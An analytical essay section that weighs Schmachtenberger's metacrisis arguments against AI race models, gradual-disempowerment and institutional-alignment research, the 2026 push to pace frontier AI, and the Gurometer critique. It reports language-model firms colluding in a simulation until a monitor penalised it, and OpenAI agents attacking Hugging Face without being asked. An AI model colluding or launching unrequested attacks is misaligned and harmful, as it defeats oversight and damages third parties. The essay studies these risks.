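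Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. For example, when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

The metacrisis texts contain no comparable model. Schmachtenberger says that rivalry makes AI dangerous, but he gives no way to compare a race between two companies with a race between five, or to estimate how much a little more trust would help. In the model, halving enmity among five teams that know neither their own capability nor anyone else's cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Two bitter rivals with the same lack of information run no risk, which counts against his claim that either rivalry or civilization has to end.

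But the model assumes that any team can have complete safety if it accepts a lower score, so a lone team would always choose complete safety. A real developer without rivals could still build a dangerous AI by mistake. The model also covers only one invention and takes the number of teams and their hostility to each other as given, whereas Schmachtenberger tries to explain where the competitors come from and why one race follows another. Merging teams, which is one recommendation drawn from the model, would also concentrate power in the way he fears.

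### Losing control without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI seized power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI does all this better and more cheaply, people lose the influence they had from being needed, which does not depend on any law.

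Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from workers and 20 per cent from companies that run on AI. If half the workers strike, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue. If the proportions were reversed, it would lose only 10 per cent and could more easily ignore the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that such losses reinforce one another. For instance, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the rules they obtain may favour even more use of AI. Competition makes it hard for any one company or state to keep people in charge, so AI would be an obligate technology in Schmachtenberger's sense.

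His account does not explain why so many people have become healthier and richer under the market if it is a misaligned superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the market had to keep people fed and educated because it depended on their work. Their argument also suggests what to measure, such as the share of income that goes to human labour.

The metacrisis texts better address the harm that people do while they are still in charge. Economies depended on human workers throughout the twentieth century, but this did not protect fisheries or prevent two world wars.

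People who lost their jobs would not necessarily lose their influence. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political power, because they vote and own property. But they live in countries that still need younger workers, and no country has yet tested whether elections would still give people power if the state needed hardly anyone.

### Aligning institutions along with AI

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the premise that an AI can do exactly what its company intends and still do harm if the company's goals conflict with everyone else's. They want to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. They argue that records of people's choices are a poor guide for this because such records cannot distinguish what someone values from what they click on impulse. They propose "thick models of value", which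 would represent lasting values separately from passing preferences and account for how people's choices affect one another.

One use they suggest is AI that negotiates agreements that benefit every side. This would be a technical version of Schmachtenberger's idea of mapping a town's concerns before anyone proposes a bridge. But the paper outlines research more than it tests ideas, and it leaves open how a company that adopted such values would survive competition from one that did not. Schmachtenberger has thought harder about that problem but has not solved it either.

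*Institutional AI* (2026) simulated a market in which language models ran rival firms that could earn more by colluding. Banning collusion in the models' instructions made no reliable difference. A system that looked for signs of collusion and penalised it reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. This is good evidence that changing incentives can work where instructions fail, although the simulated firms could not lobby to repeal the penalties.

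These researchers seem to have worked largely independently of Schmachtenberger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote before *Meditations on Moloch* appeared and cite neither Alexander nor Schmachtenberger. Bostrom retold their model in *Superintelligence*, which Schmachtenberger has discussed, so Schmachtenberger may well know the model. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *Full-Stack Alignment* do not appear to cite him, and his best-known talks came before both. One personal link is Edelman, who worked with Tristan Harris on Time Well Spent, the campaign that grew into the Center for Humane Technology.

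### Is it useful to align one AI system?

Schmachtenberger, Kulveit and Edelman all think that an AI that faithfully serves its owner could still be part of a harmful system. Many alignment researchers would accept that but put the technical problem of alignment first. The two groups disagree about how much aligning one AI system helps if the incentives around it stay the same.

Schmachtenberger thinks an obedient AI could even make things worse, for example by helping a polluting mine expand. The reply is that people can still regulate a mine, whereas an AI beyond human control might remove any chance of fixing the incentives later.

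The race model suggests another reply. If alignment researchers found a method that halved the speed a team loses by being fully safe, the effect on the teams' choices would be the same as doubling μ. With five teams, an enmity of 1, and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, the risk would fall from 60 to 20 per cent, as much as if enmity had halved. So technical work can make a race safer without changing anyone's motives, provided that rivals can copy it.

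Some developers now doubt that successful alignment would be enough. In a November 2026 memo, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Even a company with an aligned AI therefore has reason to want a limit on the race, but it cannot impose one alone.

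### The racers say they want to slow down

By September 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). The letter describes a multipolar trap, though it doesn't use the term, in which each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

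The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would help if the companies are in an assurance game, but signing required little, and the companies continued to build AI.

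Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He thought the calls in 2023 for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

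His rivals agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. They agreed that there was a problem, but not on how much to slow down, for how long, or what would count as cheating.

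American antitrust law makes a more exact agreement risky. Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

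Antitrust law exists because competitors can escape a multipolar trap at their customers' expense. Two sellers who stop undercutting each other both benefit, but their customers pay more. An agreement to slow AI could protect the public, but a court could still see it as harming customers because it would delay better products. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem because the companies would not have to agree with one another. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

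### Who would check?

Amodei's plan begins with verification by outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR. Each leading company would give these evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report any incidents, much as supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators access too.

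Evaluators inside several companies would learn how careful each one is and how capable its unreleased models are. The race model implies that if news of these capabilities spread, companies that found themselves in a close race might cut corners. So evaluators should report on precautions and keep what they learn about capabilities confidential as far as they can, although the public may need to know about a dangerous capability.

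On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord provides for some checking, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

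### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the security and alignment of its models. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong).

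The AI Futures Project estimated how much time the delay would gain. Its model puts the effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, who thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. The project expected more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones:

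| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on the waits lasting throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

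If the estimate for the training delay is right, Anthropic lost much less than six weeks of its lead, though it may still lose customers by releasing the product later. Investors did not seem worried. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors punish every act of restraint.

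The delay could also be worth more than the days it gains if Anthropic uses it to make its models harder to steal. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and the offer of a 14-day wait to slowing down to 85.

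### Can competition reward restraint?

Anthropic's delay is part of a strategy that Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) explains one way it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

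This changes the payoffs without a treaty or a regulator, a possibility that Schmachtenberger's account of competition hardly allows for. But a rival will copy a practice only if doing so costs it less than losing recruits and customers would. That pressure may be enough to spread better safety reports, but it is unlikely to produce a year's delay.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Responding to this admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the safest company's practices are inadequate. In the race model, Anthropic may make safety easier for everyone, but it also adds another strong team to the race.

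### Enforcement and the charge of regulatory capture

By November, Amodei wanted legal enforcement. He proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators embedded at every leading company, the waiting period, and government power to block the training or use of models whose safeguards have not kept pace with their capabilities. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

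David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but that companies making small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

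That is a good reason to exempt small developers from some of the rules, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, which users can download and strip of their safeguards. The charge applies less to the waiting period, which would bind only companies whose models advance the frontier. Amodei can also profit from the remedy and still be right about the danger, as DuPont was when it backed limits on CFCs.

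In September Sacks had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, everyone would know that they were seeking regulatory capture. This would be a fair test if a company could slow down alone without much disadvantage. But if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, sincere and insincere companies alike would ask for a rule that binds everyone and keep racing until they got one. The six-week delay is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but not much, because it was short.

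In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objects to who sets the pace, because he doubts that an industry with so much at stake should regulate itself, and he thinks regulation can shape incentives. His argument therefore supports stronger public enforcement, whereas Sacks used the companies' interests to argue for less.

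Politicians have been slow to regulate AI. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### The United States and China

Even a strict American law would not end the race between countries. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals. If they slowed down more than that, he thought, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

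The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America (November 2026).

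This is the beginning of an agreement, but there is no known way to check or enforce it. An incident channel can help stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it relies on each side to report its own failures. Inspectors would also need a clear definition of "human control", which could mean anything from approving every attack to being able to switch a system off.

Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows, so international coordination is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

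His plan does not require knowing in advance which game the two countries are playing. If China is racing mainly out of fear, an American pause that it can verify may persuade it to slow down too. If China would keep racing even if the United States stopped, the United States would lose part of its lead in finding out. The risk depends on how long the pause lasts before the United States can tell which is the case, and neither government has yet shown that it could verify the other's restraint.

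## Is the discourse vague, unfalsifiable or driven by gurus?

Anyone can check the algebra behind the race model's estimate of how much a little more trust would help. Critics of metacrisis circles complain that few of the claims they hear there can be checked. Some find the language too vague to assess, some say no evidence could count against the claims, and others think listeners trust a few charismatic speakers without weighing their arguments. These are separate charges, since a charismatic speaker can still make precise predictions.

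### Is there a claim under the jargon?

A statement is vague if careful readers cannot agree on what would make it false. Jargon alone does not make it vague. Biologists, for example, agree on what "mitochondria" means.

The best-known complaint comes from Decoding the Gurus, a podcast by Christopher Kavanagh, an anthropologist, and Matthew Browne, a psychologist who studies gambling. They launched it in September 2020, prompted by conspiracy theories about the pandemic, according to CQUniversity, where Browne works. In *Making Sense about Making Sense of Sensemaking* (2022), they went through a 160-minute conversation in which Schmachtenberger, Hall and Wheal discussed what sensemaking is. By their account, Hall said that one cannot simply tell someone what it is. Kavanagh and Browne compared defining it to stapling a jellyfish to a wall. Rebel Wisdom, which published the conversation, had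 presented the three men as some of the world's foremost systems thinkers and called the film by far its most popular for paying members.

The consultant Dave Snowden defined sensemaking in 2008 with the question "How do we make sense of the world so we can act in it", which the Open University quotes in its teaching material. Hall may have meant that sensemaking is a skill people learn by practice, but a skill learned that way can still be easy to define, as swimming is.

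A note that Rebel Wisdom published with *The War on Sensemaking* is typical of the style. It describes Schmachtenberger's central interest as designing civilizations, which means finding better ways of "sense-making and choice-making, individually and collectively", in the service of "conscious sustainable evolution". In plain words, people should get better at working out what is true and deciding what to do, alone and in groups, so that society can change deliberately without ruining what it depends on. Hardly anyone would disagree with that. The note omits the details that someone could dispute, including which abilities people lack, how they would acquire them and who would have to give something up.

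Other phrases in the same style do make definite claims. When Schmachtenberger called anti-rivalrous coordination "the solvent for weaponization itself", he meant that people who learn to cooperate in this way will not use that ability against outsiders. This claim can be tested, and the scientists at Los Alamos, who cooperated to build the atomic bomb, are evidence against it. The jargon therefore hides both truisms and bold claims, and a listener who cannot tell them apart may accept both equally readily.

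The fact that a text sounds deep is also weak evidence that it says something. In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues gave students grammatical sentences that a computer had assembled at random from buzzwords. On average, the students rated them 2.6 out of 5 for profundity, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound.

Some of the effective altruists who debated the metacrisis online found its vocabulary needlessly obscure. One tried to work out what "solving the metacrisis" would involve and came up with four programmes:

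- reforms that reinforce one another, such as citizens' assemblies and a basic income
- personal change, through meditation or better ways of communicating
- plans that satisfy several rival philosophies at once
- books, workshops and movements that teach people to coordinate

Two people could agree to solve the metacrisis and then take entirely different actions. This is better evidence of vagueness than the jellyfish, because it concerns what supporters want people to do.

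In 2021, another participant had urged rationalists to pay attention to the sensemaking circles. The participant granted that their conversation was much less precise, but thought it left room for ideas that a stricter group would reject too soon. By the time of the debate, the participant had become less confident and doubted that the circles had the tools to find out which of their ideas were good.

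### What would count against it?

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. The claim that rivalry will "eventually" end civilization comes close. A thousand peaceful years would not contradict it, because civilization could still end later. Nobody could confirm the claim either if civilization ended through human extinction.

Forecasts with dates make the metacrisis view easier to test. When a sceptic pressed one defender of the view for a forecast, the defender put the chance of a permanent loss of civilization at 50 per cent within 30 years, 80 per cent within 50 and 95 per cent within 100. Suppose the sceptic's own figures are 5 per cent within 30 years and 15 per cent within 100. Thirty years without such a loss would then be about twice as likely on the sceptic's view as on the defender's (95 per cent against 50), and a century without one would be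 17 times as likely (85 against 5). Evidence could therefore count against the forecast, but it would build up slowly, and people have to decide what to do long before it is strong.

The steps of the argument are easier to test than its conclusion. One step is that more competitors cause more corner-cutting. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. A strict garage risked losing customers to a lenient one. But Zack Cooper and colleagues found in 2011 that deaths from heart attacks in England had fallen faster where patients had more hospitals to choose from, although other researchers disputed the result.

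The two findings are compatible because drivers want their cars to pass, while patients want to survive. Competition should therefore lead businesses to cut corners mainly where customers benefit from it or cannot see it. AI companies are probably more like the garages, because few customers can judge how well a company has tested a model, and other people would bear much of the harm. This claim is narrower than Schmachtenberger's and has better support.

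He also makes his theory harder to test by classifying cases after their outcomes are known. He attributed Brazil's failure to protect its forest to global competition, but called the success against CFCs different in kind. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but if he treats every failure to cooperate as typical and every success as a special case, no record of treaties could count against his theory.

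He could avoid this by naming the special cases in advance. His reason for setting CFCs apart, that only some industries needed them, implies that governments will fail to restrict things that the whole economy uses. Leaded petrol is a difficult case for that rule, because most of the world's cars once ran on it and every country has now stopped selling it for cars. He could reply that drivers still had petrol and only the additive had to go, but then the rule would depend on whether a substitute is available. People could check that prediction against other products too.

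Game B's supporters can explain away failure in a similar way. If a community breaks up, they can say it was never really coherent. Anyone testing the idea should therefore decide which communities count as coherent before finding out how they fare.

### Tests with dates

Several claims could face a test within a few years if supporters and critics agreed on the terms beforehand. Here are four possibilities:

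| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between countries makes a lasting carbon tariff impossible | Look at the European Union's charge on imports at the end of 2034, when free carbon permits for the industries it covers are due to end | The full charge is in force |
| Close rivals make AI companies cut safety work | Until the end of 2029, record how long each leading company tests a model before release and how close its nearest rival is | Companies test for just as long when a rival is close |
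| Coherence helps a group understand the world | By the end of 2028, assign 100 groups at random to coherence training or to ordinary discussion of the same length, then have all of them forecast the same events | The trained groups forecast no better |
| People can live a whole Game B life | By the end of 2030, look for a community of about 150 adults that has done so for three years and publishes its accounts and the number of people who leave | No such community exists |

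The forecasting trial would be the cheapest to run, and it has a precedent. In tournaments for American intelligence agencies that began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that about an hour of training in probability made volunteers' forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. If years of sensemaking practice cannot match that, advocates of sensemaking should say what else the practice improves and how anyone could test it.

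Testing may become shorter simply because AI does more of it. For the AI test, researchers would therefore have to compare companies in the same period and consider both how thorough the tests were and how long they took.

Failing the last test would make the Game B course's timetable very hard to believe, though it would not prove that a Game B life is impossible. A single community of 150 people at the end of 2030 would have to grow by about 91 per cent a year to reach 2.5 million by the end of 2045.

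None of these tests could settle whether rivalry must end for civilization to survive. If the European charge lasts, for example, Schmachtenberger was wrong to tell Rutt that such an approach was "formally impossible", but he could still be right about arms races.

### How the Gurometer works

In Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026), Kavanagh described gurus as charismatic figures who offer broad insights and often a whole worldview. Secular gurus appeal to science, history or psychology more than to the supernatural. He and Browne rate them on what they call the Gurometer. Its eleven criteria appear in the running order of a Decoding the Gurus episode on the writer Naomi Klein:

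| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Galaxy-brainness | Claiming deep insight across many unrelated fields |
| Cultishness | Flattering followers and treating critics as unworthy |
| Anti-establishmentarianism | Insisting that experts and institutions are nearly always wrong |
| Grievance mongering | Blaming a lack of recognition on unfair treatment |
| Self-aggrandisement | Having an inflated sense of one's own importance |
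| Cassandra complex | Claiming to foresee disasters that others ignore |
| Revolutionary theories | Claiming to have overturned a whole field |
| Pseudo-profound bullshit | Saying things that sound deep but are trivial or meaningless |
| Conspiracy mongering | Explaining events by secret plots |
| Excessive profiteering | Making money from followers beyond ordinary royalties and advertising |
| Moral grandstanding | Making a show of one's own virtue |

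Kavanagh and Browne go through the criteria one by one and arrive at an overall score. They also ask some quick bonus questions and whether the person is a guru, according to the notes to Decoding the Gurus' *Gurometer* episode on Teal Swan and Scott Galloway, which is available in full only to paying subscribers. Decoding the Gurus' *Ranking the Gurus* (2024) counts a handful of past subjects as "not-really gurus".

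In *A former cult member's reaction to the “gurometer”*, Nara Petrovič (2022), a Slovenian writer who once belonged to a cult, went through an older version of the criteria line by line. He objected that the criteria referred to "heightened" traits without specifying where the heightened level begins, and he thought many of them fit the Pope, politicians and resentful professors. They also defined a guru as someone who talks pseudo-profound bullshit, so accepting the label meant accepting the verdict. He suggested comparing the best genuine guru with the clearest fraud. These comments were a sarcastic first reaction, and he later wrote a fuller response, but the suggestion is good because without such a comparison nobody knows what score an honest expert would get.

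The criteria also overlap. If each carries up to 5 points, someone with a grand theory of everything could get 5 for galaxy-brainness and 5 for revolutionary theories, or 10 points for what may be a single trait. To turn the Gurometer into a scientific measure, researchers would need to have several people score the same recordings independently and to include ordinary experts for comparison.

Kavanagh and Browne do not take the Gurometer very seriously. They published a tutorial on it, Decoding the Gurus' *The Science and the Art of Gurometry* (2023), and introduced a later scoring episode by comparing it to astrology and calling it "BEYOND science" (Decoding the Gurus' *Gurometer* (2024)). It is more useful as a list of warning signs than as a measurement.

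### Does Schmachtenberger fit?

Schmachtenberger clearly fits the guru criteria for breadth, revolutionary theories and prophecies of disaster, but that does not make him wrong. If the world's crises do share causes, anyone who describes those causes will have to talk about many fields. Prophecies of disaster can also be true, as Cassandra's were about Troy in Greek myth, so that criterion cannot separate true warnings from false ones.

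He fits the conspiracy criterion poorly, because a multipolar trap explains how a disaster can happen without anyone planning it.

Kavanagh told Clearer Thinking that responsible experts state how confident they are and do not usually offer a system that explains everything. Schmachtenberger's record on confidence is mixed. He presented both the parable of the plough and his redesign of civilization as thought experiments, but he also told Rutt that he could prove his three causes account for every catastrophic risk, and he has not published the proof. Kavanagh also said that fair criticism of institutions does not show that the critic's alternative is better. Schmachtenberger may therefore be right about Facebook and phosphate without having a workable civilization to offer.

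Trust in speakers can also spread mistakes. In 2021 Bret Weinstein, who had helped popularize Game B, promoted ivermectin, a drug for parasites, as highly effective against Covid. Large trials later found little or no benefit. Schmachtenberger is not responsible for what Weinstein said, but the case suggests that talking a lot about sensemaking does not protect people from bad conclusions.

### Wheal's reply

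Decoding the Gurus offers its subjects a right of reply, and Wheal used it three months after the episode. In their notes to *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal* (2022), the hosts called their earlier coverage "relatively scathing" and thanked him for taking it with good grace. The three men argued a little about the sensemaking video but soon moved on to how people had made sense of Covid on social media and in what the notes call the "blue church" of academia. Hall had coined that phrase for the institutions that used to settle what educated people believed. Kavanagh and Browne said afterwards that their worldview differed a fair amount from Wheal's, but they had found things to agree on.

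The older Gurometer text that Petrovič quotes says that gurus call for good-faith criticism but dismiss nearly all they receive. Wheal's appearance is evidence against placing him in that group. It does much less to answer the charge of vagueness, because a pleasant conversation about Covid does not clarify what "sensemaking" means.

Hall's way of talking drew the same complaint three years later. In *A Sense-Making Odyssey, Part 2*, Kavanagh and Browne (2025) discussed a conversation between Hall, Jordan Peterson and John Vervaeke, and joked about how many words and concepts the three could stretch to breaking point.

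### Money, monologues and peer review

The older Gurometer text gives health supplements as an example of what gurus sell. Schmachtenberger co-founded a company in that trade, Neurohacker Collective, and was its director of research and development when Rebel Wisdom published *The War on Sensemaking*. The company also produced HomeGrown Humans, where Wheal introduced him as a dear friend and colleague.

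This is a conflict of interest when he talks about supplements, but it gives him little reason to invent generator functions, because the company earns no more if they exist. The likelier problem is that listeners who admire his views on civilization may also trust his supplements. Wheal also has a business, the Flow Genome Project, which runs leadership seminars and wilderness trips for clients including Google, Nike and Goldman Sachs.

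Publishers gain more directly from the talks. The first "War on Sensemaking" film had more than 125,000 views in a month. Rebel Wisdom promoted the sequel, *War on Sensemaking II*, as a guide to surviving where nothing can be trusted, and advertised its festival on the same page. A company that sells memberships this way has some reason to keep viewers worried. Decoding the Gurus also sells subscriptions and depends on having gurus to criticise.

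The talks are hard to check because they are so long. At 150 words a minute, the conversation about sensemaking is about 24,000 words long, the length of three academic articles. By the time a listener notices a missing premise, they have usually heard the next five claims, whereas a reader can stop and go back. Kavanagh thinks online gurus mainly take people's time, because someone can spend hundreds of hours on such material and feel educated without having done the dull exercises that teach a subject.

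Schmachtenberger does not seem to have published his main argument in a peer-reviewed journal, although Hagens published his account of the superorganism in one. Reviewers miss many errors, but one would probably have asked Schmachtenberger how he arrived at $10,000 for a barrel of oil and would have made him settle on either two or three generator functions.

### Old criticisms of capitalism

Some readers on the left find the ideas clear enough but not new. One participant in the effective altruists' debate had many friends who call themselves anarchists and say the same things about growth, competition and changing the whole system. These friends blame capitalism, whereas the metacrisis writers blame modernity.

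Much of the analysis is old. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* in 1867 that competition imposes the laws of capitalism on each capitalist as "external coercive laws", whatever the capitalist's character. This is the multipolar trap as it applies to companies. In the same book he complained that cities consume food from the countryside without returning its nutrients to the soil, the kind of problem Schmachtenberger calls an open loop.

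But Schmachtenberger's claim covers more than capitalism. His examples include tribes that lived thousands of years before it. The Soviet Union, which had no capitalists, also drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton. An anarchist could accept the Soviet example, since anarchists also object to states, but it is harder to fit into a theory that blames only private profit.

Renaming an old idea does not make it false, but it makes people lose sight of the old objections. For instance, Schmachtenberger wants separate accounts for atoms, energy and bits. After the First World War, the Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath proposed planning an economy in physical quantities, without money. Ludwig von Mises objected in 1920 that without prices, planners cannot weigh one resource against another, as the two battery designs illustrate. Economists argued about this for decades, and anyone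 who proposes separate accounts today still has to answer Mises's objection.

### Young ideas in spoken form

Defenders can say that conversation suits ideas that are still forming. A good interviewer does some of a reviewer's work. Rutt pressed Schmachtenberger on whether his argument implied never doing anything, and Hagens made him explain why states fail to protect their own forests. Schmachtenberger made some of his clearest statements in answer to such questions. Friendly hosts are less useful, and a correction made in one podcast does not reach people who heard only an earlier one.

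The written work is also plainer than the talk. One effective altruist found the Consilience Project's essay "Technology is Not Values Neutral" mostly lucid. Its proposed remedy was clear enough for the same reader to criticize it as too optimistic, because it asks designers to foresee a technology's indirect effects on society, which is very hard.

Young fields also normally have more questions than results. But the Rutt Doc dates from 2012, so supporters have had time to run small experiments, such as comparing the forecasting accuracy of trained and untrained groups.

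Academic researchers have taken up similar themes. In a 2024 article in a Royal Society journal, Peter Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues described 14 "Anthropocene traps", including short-termism, misinformation and dependence on growth. They defined each trap, judged how far it had advanced and mapped how the traps might reinforce one another. Other researchers can dispute any of those judgements separately, which is much harder to do with claims made in a three-hour conversation.
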